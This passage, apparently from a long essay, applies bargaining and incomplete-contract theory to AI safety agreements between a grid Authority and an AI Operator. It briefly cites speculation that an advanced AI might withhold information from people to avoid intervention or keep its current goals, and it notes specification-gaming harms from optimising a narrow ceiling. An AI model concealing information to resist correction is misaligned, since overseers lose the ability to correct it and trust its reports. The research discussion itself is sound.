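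A company that keeps bringing something new gives the host government a reason to treat it well, as in Thomas and Worrall's model. A factory that depends on parts and buyers abroad is also worth much less to a government that seizes it. Local allies can protect an investor too. Eden and colleagues describe two American copper companies in Chile, which nationalised the industry in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and received nearly full compensation. Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, received none. In Mexico's car industry, the government was strongest at the start, when foreign companies wanted access to its market. The companies gained power once local suppliers and dealers depended on them.

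Governments can also restrain each other. Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing ‘Bargaining Model’?*, argues that home and host governments now negotiate general rules on foreign investment, and that these rules limit what any one company and host can bargain over. For example, an investment treaty can restrict a host's ability to change terms it has already accepted. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* presents such treaties as a remedy for hold-up. In its model, however, a few poor countries that sign can lead all the others to sign, leaving all of them worse off.

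### The company with a data centre

The rest of this section applies these findings to AI by inference. A data centre is the part of an AI business most like a mine, because its building, grid connection, cooling system and permits are worth little anywhere else. Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can be copied to another country, and chips can be shipped out if export rules allow. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that training runs depend far less on location than other AI work, so a company can move training more easily than a service that must respond quickly to local users.

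A government with spare electricity, unlike Vernon's hosts, may be in a strong position before anything is built. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), companies can plan a data centre in months, but permits for power and land can take years, and the reported wait for a grid connection in the UK is about eight to ten years. However, Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* points out that a country offering cheap electricity and a tax holiday gives the investor the value of its scarce electricity, and that hosts competing for the same projects often make such offers.

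Once a data centre is built, the long wait for power elsewhere makes it harder for the company to leave. The host could then raise electricity prices or taxes, or demand looser or stricter terms in a shared safety specification. Brookings reports that some American governors are turning to new taxes on data centres' energy use. Unless such a tax exempted existing sites, it would fall on companies that have already chosen where to build.

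However, chips lose value as better ones appear, so a data centre needs repeated investment, and a company that stopped sending new chips would leave a hostile host with an ageing site. This makes a data centre safer from seizure than a mine. The need for new chips also gives leverage to the government that controls their export. Quartz observes that American export controls give Washington this leverage over every country that wants to build AI infrastructure. A host considering a seizure would have to weigh Washington's response as well as the company's, and a company could lose its supply of chips for reasons unrelated to its host.

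### The public body that has rebuilt its work

A public body that reorganises its work around an AI system faces the opposite risk. Besides closing its control room, the Authority may have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and connect its equipment to the Operator's software, and it cannot recover those costs if it leaves. Its staff also forget how to run the grid by hand. The developer has often sunk much less in this customer, because it can sell the same model to others. Its position may also strengthen as it releases better models, as in Kobrin's industries with changing technology.

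A small state may be in the same position towards a foreign developer. Deloitte cites Oxford Internet Institute research finding that only 34 countries host public AI computing capacity, and only 24 of them have enough for training. Governments have responded by buying "sovereign" AI, which promises more domestic control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI offer more control over computing, data and local deployment, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on these companies. A government might keep its data at home and still need the supplier for updates.

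| | Company with a data centre | Public body that relies on a system |
|---|---|---|
| What is sunk | Building, grid connection, cooling, permits | Closed fallback, retraining, new procedures, custom connections |
| What can still move | Model weights, staff, training runs, chips if export rules allow | Data in open formats, general skills, an independently owned specification |
| What increases dependence | Long waits for power elsewhere, local customers who need fast responses | A single supplier, lost manual skills, frequent updates only the developer can make |
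| What reduces dependence | Sites in several countries, local allies, repeated investment | Rival suppliers, portable data, open-weight models, a working manual fallback |

A shared safety specification could make it easier to change suppliers. If the Authority owns the world model and the specification, it can check a rival's AI against the same blackout ceiling. If the world model relies on the Operator's private data, or the Operator owns the verifier, changing suppliers means starting again. Either way, the rival would need its own certificate, and getting one might take long enough for the Operator to keep some leverage.

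If the Authority already has a copy of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run, the developer cannot threaten to withdraw it. The Authority would still need chips, engineers and a new certificate after each change to the model.

The grid example shows the value of a rival. Without one, the Authority refused to sign because it foresaw a 75/25 split. Suppose a rival is able to take over, and that this ability raises the Authority's outside option after the closure from 10 to 30 and lowers the Operator's from 60 to 40, even if the rival never runs the grid. The surplus is still 30, but the Operator now gets 55 and the Authority 45, or 35 after the cost of closing the room, so the Authority signs.

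The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* recommends that states that cannot supply everything themselves become indispensable in one part of the AI ecosystem, such as energy, data or specialised models, to gain leverage over the rest. Each side would then depend on the other, but a state whose leverage came from cheap electricity would lose it if other countries offered the same.

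The Authority could also follow Thomas and Worrall and hand over the grid one district at a time, with the Operator's share rising as more districts join. An Operator that demanded new terms after the first district would lose the remaining districts, but this threat ends once the last district is handed over. In the model, the company must invest again every year, so it always has something to withhold, whereas a control room closes only once. After the final handover, the Authority would need something else that the Operator wants every year, such as fresh operating data or a renewed permit, or it would have to keep part of the old control room open.

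## Who decides when the specification does not cover a situation?

The Authority can refuse to renew a permit on a known date. Other disputes will start without warning, when something happens that the specification does not cover and somebody has to decide whether the AI carries on. Economists call an agreement that leaves such cases open an incomplete contract. Much of their work on these contracts concerns the residual control right, which is the right to decide the open cases, because whoever holds it has an advantage in later bargaining.

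### Where the gaps come from

Every policy either keeps the blackout probability in the grid example below 1 in 1,000 or does not, but the certificate covers only what is in the world model. A solar storm can drive stray currents through long power lines, and if nobody included such storms in the model, the certificate does not cover the AI's behavior during one. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include every effect relevant to the specification, and to overstate the possibilities where feasible. They also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations itself, so developers should assume that conditions will drift from those they planned for.

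The world model may also contain an outcome that the specification has no term for. Suppose the AI avoids large blackouts by running one district at low voltage for weeks, which burns out motors in thousands of homes. The ceiling counts only blackouts that affect more than a million people, so the policy passes. Adding "no harm to customers" would not solve this, because "harm" is vague and people disagree about its edge cases. Dalrymple and colleagues note that measurable stand-ins for harm can work well in normal conditions but fail once a system optimises for them. An AI optimising to meet a strict ceiling may therefore cause outcomes the specification doesn't cover more often than chance would suggest.

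Sometimes the verifier reaches no conclusion. Some methods would have to run forever to check every possible input, so they always leave some unchecked. Before deployment this does little harm, because a system without a certificate stays off the grid. It matters more when conditions change while the AI is running and nobody has finished the new check.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, treat such gaps as normal. They compare the designer of an AI's reward function to the writer of an employee's contract. Both overlook some cases, leave out others to save effort, and want some things they cannot express in a form that a court or a learning algorithm can use. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their paper concerns one designer and one AI, so applying it to several bargaining parties is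 an inference.

One of the causes of incompleteness that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list becomes more important when there are several parties. A party that knows about a missing case may keep quiet, because raising it would reveal information that makes the deal worth less to that party. They doubt that this carries over easily to a designer and a machine, but it fits the Operator and the Authority well. An Operator that knew its AI handled ice storms badly might prefer a specification that did not mention them.

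Adding more terms to a specification does not always improve it, either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argued for paying teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding test scores, because the reward would draw effort away from goals that are harder to measure. A strict limit on large blackouts, which are easy to count, could likewise draw the Operator's attention away from voltage quality.

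### The right to decide as a bargaining position

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. When listing every right over an asset costs too much, it may be best for one party to buy all the residual rights. They define ownership as this purchase. The other party loses those rights, which creates distortions. So one firm should buy another when gaining control improves its own management more than losing control harms the other's.

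Hart and Moore developed the theory further in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). According to Tirole's survey *Incomplete Contracts* (1999), the theory's central idea is that property rights determine the parties' bargaining power when they later settle the terms of trade. A party with that power can protect more of its investment, so it invests more.

The Authority and the Operator might both spend money on improving the grid's world model. Suppose the party with the residual right over the model would keep half the value of every improvement if they separated, and the other party would keep none. An improvement worth R to the partnership then raises the holder's outside option by R/2. The surplus rises by the other R/2, and the Nash solution divides this equally. The holder gets three quarters of R and the other party gets a quarter, whoever paid for the improvement.

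Suppose also that the Authority knows the network better, so that spending i on the model returns 20√i if the Authority does it and 10√i if the Operator does. The formula for an investor who keeps only a share of the return gives these net gains for the two parties together:

| Who holds the right | From the Authority's investment | From the Operator's investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 93.75 | 10.94 | 104.69 |
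| Operator | 43.75 | 23.44 | 67.19 |
| Both, each with a veto over use after a split | 75.00 | 18.75 | 93.75 |

Efficient investment by both parties would yield 125. None of the arrangements reaches that, but the best one gives the right to decide to the party whose investment matters more. This is the theory's general rule for investments that a contract cannot dictate.

The theory also favours keeping closely related assets together. Tirole describes an inventor whose invention is useful only with two other assets. If one partner owns both, the inventor bargains with that partner and may keep half the value. If two partners own one each, all three must agree, and the inventor may keep only a third. A world model is of little use without a verifier that can read it, so giving them to different bodies would add a party that could demand something for approving a patch. The parties might still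 separate them, since a second approval can catch errors, but this would weaken incentives to improve the model.

### An event that nobody wrote down

Suppose something happens that the specification does not cover while the AI is running the grid. If the AI continues, the Operator gets 30 and the Authority gets minus 10, and if it stops, both get zero.

If the Authority has the right to decide, it can insist on stopping, so both parties get zero if they fail to agree. Running on creates 20 in total, and the Nash solution gives each party 10. The Operator pays the Authority 20, of which 10 covers the Authority's loss. If the Operator has the right, it runs on, because the Authority would pay at most 10 to prevent this and the Operator would want at least 30 to stop.

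Now suppose the Authority's loss is 50. If the Authority decides, the AI stops, because the Operator could offer at most 30 to keep it running. If the Operator decides, it can threaten to keep the AI running, which would leave the Operator with 30 and the Authority with minus 50. Stopping saves them 20 in total, which they split equally if the Authority pays the Operator 40 to stop. If no payment can reach the Operator in time, the AI keeps running and the harm occurs.

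| Authority's loss | Who decides | Can they pay in time? | Result | Operator | Authority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Authority | Yes | Runs on | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | Authority | No | Stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Operator | Either | Runs on | 30 | −10 | 20 |
| 50 | Authority | Either | Stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | Operator | Yes | Stops | 40 | −40 | 0 |
| 50 | Operator | No | Runs on | 30 | −50 | −20 |

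When the parties can pay each other, the AI does whatever is best for the two together, and the right to decide affects only how they divide the money. Economists call this the Coase theorem. But a disturbance on a power grid can develop in seconds, and few public bodies could approve a payment that quickly. Without payments, the system always stops if the Authority decides and always keeps running if the Operator decides.

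Either party can then make the wrong choice, and with these numbers each mistake costs 20. The Authority should decide if more than half of the uncovered events are severe. If a severe event would cost the Authority 500 instead of 50, continuing to run during one would cost the parties 470 in total, and the Authority should decide even if only about one uncovered event in 24 were severe. This argument is separate from the one about investment, and the two can support giving the decision to different parties. An Operator with better engineers might have the more valuable investment to protect, while the Authority is responsible for the worst outcomes.

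The holder of the right also gains from gaps in the specification. An Operator that can collect 40 for stopping is better off than under a specification that required it to stop without payment. An Authority that can charge for permission gets 10 from the milder event, but it would lose 10 if the specification had allowed the AI to run. Neither has much reason to point out the missing case during drafting.

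### Having the right and being able to use it

In 1997 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a choice, from real authority, the ability to make it in practice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that an agent in Aghion and Tirole's model has less reason to learn about its environment if its principal has both the right to overrule it and the information needed to do so. A principal who stays uninformed can credibly promise not to interfere, and may therefore get a better-informed agent.

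An Authority that has closed its control room sees the grid mostly through the Operator's data. It may have the right to stop the AI, but if an alarm sounds, the Authority will probably do what the Operator recommends, so the Operator has real authority over the event. The Authority can install its own sensors and hire its own engineers, but an Operator that expects the Authority to overrule it may spend less on studying rare events.

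The advice to stay uninformed is risky in a safety agreement. It works when the agent's mistakes do the principal little harm, but the Authority most needs its right when a mistake would do it serious harm. A reasonable compromise would be for the Authority to monitor for signs of severe events and leave minor ones to the Operator. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that an advanced AI might similarly share less information if it expected people to use that information to intervene.

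### Ruling out without ruling in

Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, study contracts that resemble safety specifications. The parties list the outcomes they are willing to consider and commit to ignore all others. Later, they bargain freely over the outcomes on the list. Such a contract rules some outcomes out but does not rule any in. An impresario and a pianist, for example, might fix the fee for a concert and leave the music open. (Hart and Moore later argued that a contract also shapes what each party feels entitled to.)

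A long list makes it easier to adapt but leaves more to bargain over, which discourages investment. In one example, a buyer needs a part worth 20, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be 10 or 16. Before learning the cost, the buyer must make an investment that is useless without the part.

In this example, a buyer values a part at 20, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be 10 or 16. A tight contract fixes the price at 10, so the seller supplies the part only when its cost is 10. The buyer gains 5 on average and the seller gains nothing. A loose contract allows any price from 10 to 16, so the seller always supplies the part. If the cost is 16, the price is 16 and the buyer gains 4. If the cost is 10, they split the gain equally at a price of 15, and the buyer gains 5. The loose contract raises the average total gain from 5 to 7 but lowers the buyer's average from 5 to 4.5.

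If the investment costs 4.5 or less, the loose contract is better. Between 4.5 and 5, the buyer will invest only if the tight contract applies at least part of the time, though that contract sometimes prevents a worthwhile trade. Above 5, the buyer abandons the project, although it would be worth doing at any cost up to 7. By analogy, parties who have to sink large sums into a shared AI system may do better with a specification that sometimes stops the AI unnecessarily.

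A specification resembles these contracts because it limits outcomes without choosing among the permitted ones. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that the system gains nothing by going beyond it. A limit on blackouts, for example, does not determine which power plants should run, so someone still has to decide that.

The two forms treat unforeseen outcomes differently, however. Hart and Moore's contracts exclude any outcome that is not on the parties' list, including one that nobody thought of, whereas a specification that names forbidden outcomes permits the unexpected ones. To get the protection of Hart and Moore's form, the parties would have to list the conditions under which the AI may act. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a version of this called conservative safety predicates, which are conditions that are sufficient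 for safety but not necessary. The drawback is that the AI will also stay out of situations it could have handled well.

Hart and Moore also find it more important to fix the price than the quality, because the parties' interests in the price are directly opposed, whereas both benefit to some extent from choosing the right quality. In the grid example, the parties' interests are opposed over the ceiling, so they should fix it and can leave the choice of plants open. But all of this depends on Hart and Moore's assumption that the parties can commit not to renegotiate the list.

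### Four possible defaults

A specification can include a default rule for the cases it does not otherwise cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on Hart's observation that the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the next one. The default therefore affects the outcome even if the parties always agree on something else. The table shows the payoffs under several defaults for the same two events, with the Operator's payoff first and the Authority's second. It assumes that the parties can pay each other in time, except in the last row, where the AI acts before anyone can bargain.

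| Default | Authority's loss is 10 | Authority's loss is 50 | Who gains leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, at no cost to the Authority | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | Authority |
| Stop, at a cost of 40 to the Authority | 30, −10 | 10, −30 | Operator |
| Retreat to a fallback that gives 10 and 0 | 15, 5 | 10, 0 | Whoever controls the fallback |
| Ask a body that picks the higher total and orders no payment | 30, −10 | 0, 0 | Whoever informs the body |
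| Let the AI decide, if it favours the Operator | 30, −10 | 30, −50 | Whoever trains the AI |

Stopping helps the Authority only if it can manage without the system. Suppose it has closed its control room, so that stopping the AI causes outages that cost it 40. In the milder event, the parties gain 60 by keeping the AI running instead of stopping it, and splitting that gain equally leaves the Operator with 30 and the Authority with minus 10. They would get the same amounts if the Operator had the right to decide. In the severe event, the Authority would even let the AI keep running in return for a payment of 20, because stopping it has become nearly as harmful as the event.

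A verified fallback reduces what either side can gain by threatening the other. If the fallback gives the Operator 10 and the Authority 0, the parties can gain only 10 by leaving it in the milder event, and they have no reason to leave it in the severe one. The backup that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend would take over when monitors found that the world model's assumptions no longer held. It would have to meet only a smaller core specification, under weaker assumptions about its surroundings, so fewer situations would fall outside that specification. A power grid's backup, for example, might only keep hospitals supplied and protect the main lines.

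The parties would then argue about how sensitive the monitor should be, since the Operator earns more when the AI stays in control. They would also have to decide who runs the backup. If the Operator ran it, it could threaten to withdraw it. The Authority could instead have its own backup by keeping a skeleton staff in its old control room.

**Asking a named body**, such as a panel of engineers, lets the decision use information that nobody had at the signing. But the panel needs time, so the parties still have to choose what the AI does while it deliberates, and the party that prefers this interim action gains from delay. Tirole also points out that judges and arbitrators may not study a case carefully, may lack the background to understand it, may have their own preferences, or may collude with one side. He suggests that such distrust helps explain why governments reward inventors with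 patents, despite the monopolies these create, instead of asking a judge to price each invention. An arbitrator that wants future cases has a reason to be fair, but it is still only as well informed as the people who brief it.

**Letting the AI fill the gap** is closest to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hope for. They describe a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes and knocks over a vase in its path because the reward does not mention vases. A person paid by the box walks around the vase, since she knows that her employer, a court or her colleagues would blame her for breaking it. If the boxes held medical equipment for urgent cases, few people would mind about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need AI that can predict such judgments in context, so a fixed list of values would not be enough.

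When the parties disagree, it is unclear whose judgment the AI should predict. The Operator's engineers may regard a week of low voltage as normal, but the people whose refrigerators fail may not. Whoever trains the AI can influence whose judgment it predicts, and the verifier cannot protect against this because the case lies outside the specification. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also warn that an advanced AI that expected people to rewrite its goals might withhold information to keep its current goals, even though the parties would be relying on it to report gaps in its instructions.

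### Do the gaps matter at all?

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that such gaps need not make the parties worse off. People who sign a contract rationally must have some idea of how much they might gain or lose, even if they cannot yet describe the events that would cause it. They can describe those events later.

Tirole gives the example of a research unit that may invent something useful for a client, though nobody can describe the invention in advance. The contract lets the unit describe it afterwards, and the client either takes it at a price fixed at the start or refuses it and pays nothing. If the parties cannot renegotiate, this works as well as a contract that described the invention from the beginning.

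In the grid example, a similar clause could let the Authority name a price in any uncovered event, and the Operator would have to either pay it or stop the AI. In the milder event, the Authority would ask for just under 30 and the Operator would pay. In the severe event, the Authority would ask for more than 50 and the Operator would stop the AI. The parties would make the right decision in both events, even though the specification describes neither.

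Tirole acknowledges that the result has conditions. One is that the parties gain nothing by insuring each other against events that leave their preferences unchanged. Another is that learning which of two such events occurred reveals nothing about how hard anyone worked. The second condition is doubtful for AI safety. A solar storm and a software fault could harm both parties equally, so the price clause would treat them alike. But the fault might show that the Operator had skipped its tests, and a contract that could describe both events in advance would penalise only the fault. The clause also works only if someone names and accepts a price before the event is over.

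The main reply to Maskin and Tirole is that parties will renegotiate. The client in Tirole's example can refuse the invention, pretending it is useless, and then buy it under a new deal. If the two parties split the gains equally, the client pays half of what the invention is worth, even if the original contract set a higher price. Ilya Segal's result about complex environments and a 1999 paper by Hart and Moore also rely on renegotiation.

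Tirole presents the dispute as a dialogue between two theorists. One says no court would block a new deal that both sides want. The other answers that courts could commit to blocking it, just as they send people to prison even though imprisonment is inefficient once the crime is over. Maskin and Tirole proved a version of their result that allows renegotiation, but it requires stronger assumptions, including that all the parties dislike risk.

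The price clause for the grid has this weakness too. In the milder event, the Operator could refuse to pay nearly 30, stop the AI and propose a new deal. The two would then bargain from zero and settle on 20, the same amount the Operator would have paid if the agreement had given the Authority the right to decide.

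## What makes an agreement renegotiation-proof?

The price clause failed because nothing stopped the Operator and the Authority from replacing it once both preferred a new deal. An agreement is renegotiation-proof if there is never a time when all the parties would rather replace it. Economists use the term both for contracts that a court enforces and for agreements that hold only because each party expects to lose by cheating.

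### Contracts that a court enforces

Suppose the Authority wants the Operator to test its AI thoroughly but cannot see whether it does. Thorough testing cuts the chance of a blackout this year from 40% to 10%. The Operator dislikes risk, so a payment of w gives it utility √w, and testing lowers its utility by 3. The contract pays it 100 if no blackout occurs and nothing if one does. The Operator's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 if it tests and 0.6 × 10 = 6 if it doesn't, so the contract gives it just enough reason to test.

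Once testing is over, the risk serves no purpose. The contract will cost the Authority 90 on average, but the Operator values it no more than a guaranteed payment of 81. Both would gain by replacing it with a guaranteed 85. An Operator that expects this offer will get 85 whether it tests or not, so it won't test.

If the parties foresee the switch to 85, they can just as well sign for 85 at the start. The same holds for any renegotiation they foresee, because they can write the new terms for that situation into the original contract. Economists can therefore study only contracts that nobody will want to renegotiate and still cover every outcome the parties could reach. But the parties may be worse off than if they could promise never to renegotiate, because that promise would let them use contracts like the one that pays 100 or nothing.

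In 1990 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole found that if the parties can renegotiate after the agent has worked but before the result is known, no contract makes the agent work hard with certainty. In 1988 Oliver Hart and Tirole had studied a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer would pay. The seller would like to commit to a high price, but once the buyer turns it down, both would gain from a lower one, so a patient buyer waits. Mathias Dewatripont found a similar difficulty in employment contracts when the firm has private information.

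Some safety terms presumably have the same problem. A specification might try to deter breaches by requiring the AI to be halted for a month after each one. But once a breach has happened, the halt would cost both parties money, so they may agree to waive it.

Writing every foreseen change into the contract assumes that long contracts cost little. *Strategic renegotiation* (Huberman and Kahn, 1988) gives an example in which complexity is costly, so the parties sign a contract they expect to replace, and replacing it is socially desirable. A specification with planned patches could be a sensible contract of this kind.

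### The compliance game

Usually no court can bind two governments. Suppose two neighbouring countries, North and South, each run a power grid with an AI and have promised to keep to the same limit on blackouts. The grids are connected, so a blackout in one country can spread to the other. Each year, each country either complies or cheats by running its lines too hard. The table gives North's payoff for the year first and South's second.

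| | South complies | South cheats |
|---|---|---|
| North complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| North cheats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single year, each country does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Over many years with no known end, the threat of future losses can keep both complying. If the discount factor δ is 0.8, complying forever is worth 2 + 1.6 + 1.28 + ... = 10.

The simplest threat is that if either country ever cheats, both will cheat forever. A country that cheats then gets 3 now and 1 in every later year, worth 7 in total, so it prefers to comply. The threat deters cheating whenever δ is at least one half. It is also credible in the usual sense, because once one country cheats every year, the other can't gain by complying alone. Economists call a set of strategies subgame-perfect if no party can gain by changing only its own strategy at any point, including points that the parties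 never expect to reach.

However, the countries can talk after North cheats, and both then face a future worth 5 if they carry out the threat and 10 if they forgive. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who believe they can cooperate will not stop cooperating just because one of them once cheated. But if South always forgives, North can get 3 by cheating and then return to compliance, for a total of 3 + 8 = 11. That is more than the 10 it gets by complying, so it would cheat every time.

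### A penalty the victim wants to keep

The countries can agree on a different penalty. If North cheats, then the next year North complies while South does not, so North gets 0 and South gets 3. After that, both comply again. If North refuses to serve its penalty, the penalty starts again the next year. The same rule applies to South.

North has to pass two checks, and the payoffs after the second year are the same in each comparison:

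- **Cheating in an ordinary year.** Complying brings 2 now and 2 next year, worth 2 + 2δ. Cheating brings 3 now and 0 next year. North complies if 2 + 2δ ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ ½.
- **Refusing the penalty.** Serving it brings 0 now and 2 next year, worth 2δ. Refusing means cheating while South also cheats, which brings 1 now and 0 next year. North serves the penalty if 2δ ≥ 1, which again means δ ≥ ½.

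South has no reason to be lenient, because it gets 3 in the penalty year and would get 2 by complying. With δ at 0.8, the futures compare as follows:

| From now on | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply every year | 10 | 10 |
| Both cheat every year | 5 | 5 |
| North serves a one-year penalty, then both comply | 8 | 11 |

North would prefer to skip the penalty, but South would lose 1 by agreeing. The penalty therefore survives renegotiation, unlike permanent mutual cheating.

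No penalty could work if δ were below one half. A country can always get at least 1 a year by cheating, so the worst possible penalty is permanent mutual cheating, and even that would fail. Renegotiation therefore doesn't make cooperation any harder to sustain here. Farrell and Maskin note that this is unusual. It happens because one country can push the other down to the worst payoff it would accept while doing well itself.

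### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

Under Farrell and Maskin's basic definition, a subgame-perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if no future it prescribes after one history is strictly better for every party than a future it prescribes after another. B. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently proposed the same condition in 1989. An agreement with permanent mutual cheating as its penalty fails this condition, because the penalty gives each country 5 while another future in the same agreement gives each 10.

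The definition is weak because it compares an agreement's futures only with each other. An agreement in which both countries cheat every year, whatever has happened, passes this test because it has only one future. An agreement is *strongly renegotiation-proof* if it passes the weak test and none of its futures is strictly worse for every party than some other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement. Cheating every year fails the strong test, since the agreement with the one-year penalty gives both countries more. The one-year penalty passes, because no possible future gives South 11 or more and North more than 8.

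Farrell and Maskin also give a way to check whether patient players can sustain a given division of the gains. For each player, there must be a penalty that leaves that player with less than its agreed payoff, however it responds, while the other player gets at least its own agreed payoff. In the compliance game, where the agreed payoff is 2 each, North gets at most 1 during its penalty and South gets 3.

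Lopsided agreements are often not renegotiation-proof. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that share a market and choose how much to produce. If patient firms could not renegotiate, they could split the monopoly profit in almost any proportion. With renegotiation, each firm must get more than a ninth of it for the agreement to hold. To punish a firm that earns almost nothing, its rival must produce so much that it hurts itself too, and the two will soon agree to stop. If the firms compete on price, each needs about 32%. A safety agreement that leaves one party with very little might be fragile for the same reason.

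A party that depends on another's information also has to make concessions. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) models a decision-maker who repeatedly takes advice from a better-informed expert with different aims. A threat to ignore the expert forever after one lie would keep the expert honest if the decision-maker could be relied on to carry it out, but both sides would want to drop it. Under the weak definition, the decision-maker can never get close to its best outcome. The expert can be truthful, but only if the decision-maker uses the information partly in the expert's favour. An Authority that learns about the grid only from the Operator may have to set a somewhat looser ceiling in return for honest reports, though the model assumes that the truth eventually comes out.

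Renegotiation can do more harm to agreements with a fixed end date. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006), a set of notes, gives an example in which two players meet twice. In the last meeting they can settle on payoffs of 3 each or 1 each, and neither player would deviate alone from either outcome. In the first meeting they could get 4 each, but either could cheat and get 5. If the players are patient enough, the threat of choosing 1 instead of 3 at the end deters cheating. But if they can talk again before the last meeting, they will choose 3 whatever has happened, so the threat no longer works and they can't get 4 in the first meeting.

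Ray also describes a lender whose only lasting threat is to move a borrower who defaults to a less profitable project. The lender earns the same interest either way, so it has no reason to relent, but the poorer project can absorb only loans up to a certain size. Suppose the limit is 12 and the safe loan, counting back from the final date, is 10, then 11, then 12.1. At 12.1 the lender would lose interest by switching projects, so it can't use that threat to protect the loan one period earlier, which falls back to 10. Cooperation therefore rises and collapses in cycles even though nobody cheats.

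### Paying with something other than safety

The one-year penalty has a drawback in a safety agreement, because it compensates South for North's offence by letting South run its own grid above the blackout ceiling for a year. Compensating the injured party with something else, such as money, electricity or access to data, would be better. This application to safety agreements is an inference.

However, a fine alone does not work. Suppose that after North cheats, both countries go on complying and North owes a fine of F. If North refuses to pay and cheats again, it gets 3 this year instead of 2 − F, and at worst owes F again next year. Refusing gains it 1 + F now and loses it at most δF later, so North always refuses, however large the fine.

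Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, solve this by combining the fine with a one-period punishment, in which the players take actions that are bad for the cheater. Cooperation then resumes, but the cheater hands over most of its gains in every later period. If the players are patient and each can afford payments more than three times the largest payoff in the game, a strongly renegotiation-proof agreement always exists, and the players can reach almost any efficient division of the gains. Baliga and Evans acknowledge that a cheater might reject such one-sided terms as unfair, though in their view it has little to complain about after breaking an agreement it chose to sign.

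They also show that some part of any such penalty must waste value, unless the parties would cooperate even in a one-off game. The parties to a safety agreement could try to choose a form of waste that doesn't reduce safety. For example, South might stop selling North electricity for a year and take the fine as compensation for its lost sales, while both grids stay within the ceiling. All of these penalties require South to know that North cheated, which a verifier trusted by both countries could help with.

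### The dispute over the definitions

Kivinen and Kuzmics (revised July 2026) report that researchers widely accept weak renegotiation-proofness as necessary but have not agreed on how to strengthen it. Farrell and Maskin thought the strong version might be too strict, because it can reject an agreement by comparing it with an alternative that is not credible either. In some games, including their price competition between two firms, patient players have no strongly renegotiation-proof agreement. By contrast, Evans and Maskin (1989) prove in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that in almost every two-player game, patient players have an efficient agreement that is weakly renegotiation-proof.

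Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a counterexample to one step of Farrell and Maskin's proof of the theorem behind the check for a division of the gains. They supplied a correct proof under slightly stricter conditions. The compliance game does not depend on the theorem, since one can check each of its futures directly.

Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti proposed a different rule for symmetric games in 1993. Roughly, a player can object to a penalty only if another equilibrium exists in which nobody ever faces a future as bad. A penalty that hurts both players is therefore acceptable if it is no harsher than necessary. In the compliance game with δ at 0.8, one year of mutual cheating is too short to deter anyone, but two years are enough and leave the cheater with a future worth 8.2. North's one-year penalty leaves it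 with 8, so North could object to it under this rule. Farrell and Maskin's rule instead allows the one-year penalty and rejects the two years of mutual cheating, because both countries would rather skip them.

*Reneging and Renegotiation* assumes that players will doubt a past cheater's new promises. This assumption allows much more cooperation in some games and rules out efficient agreements in others. It is plausible for governments, which remember broken promises, but a party's leadership might have changed since it cheated.

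Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, challenge even the weak definition by asking what happens if someone turns down an offer to renegotiate. Suppose cheating triggers seven years of mutual cheating, which leaves each country with about 6 if δ is 0.8. If North offered to return to compliance immediately and South accepted, both would get 10. But under the agreed rules, a country that rejects such an offer gets a reward, and the country that made it must serve three years of the harsher penalty. South would therefore refuse and get 12.4, leaving North with 5.1, so North never makes the offer.

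The mutual punishment then continues even though both countries want to end it. Safronov and Strulovici compare this to rewarding someone who exposes a bribe. The logic holds, but it would be strange for two governments to punish a proposal to resume obeying a safety limit, and the public would probably not accept it. Safronov and Strulovici's *Contestable Norms* (2018) concludes that agreements able to withstand proposals for change may be inefficient even if the parties can interact and propose changes as often as they like.

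### When the talks can fail

Renegotiation-proofness also leaves out bargaining power. Miller and Watson point out in an early draft of *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation* that players have nothing to bargain over if they behave the same way whether or not they reach agreement. In their model, the players negotiate every period and can pay each other. If they fail to agree, they make no payments and may act wastefully until the next talks. If they agree, they divide the gain over disagreement in fixed proportions.

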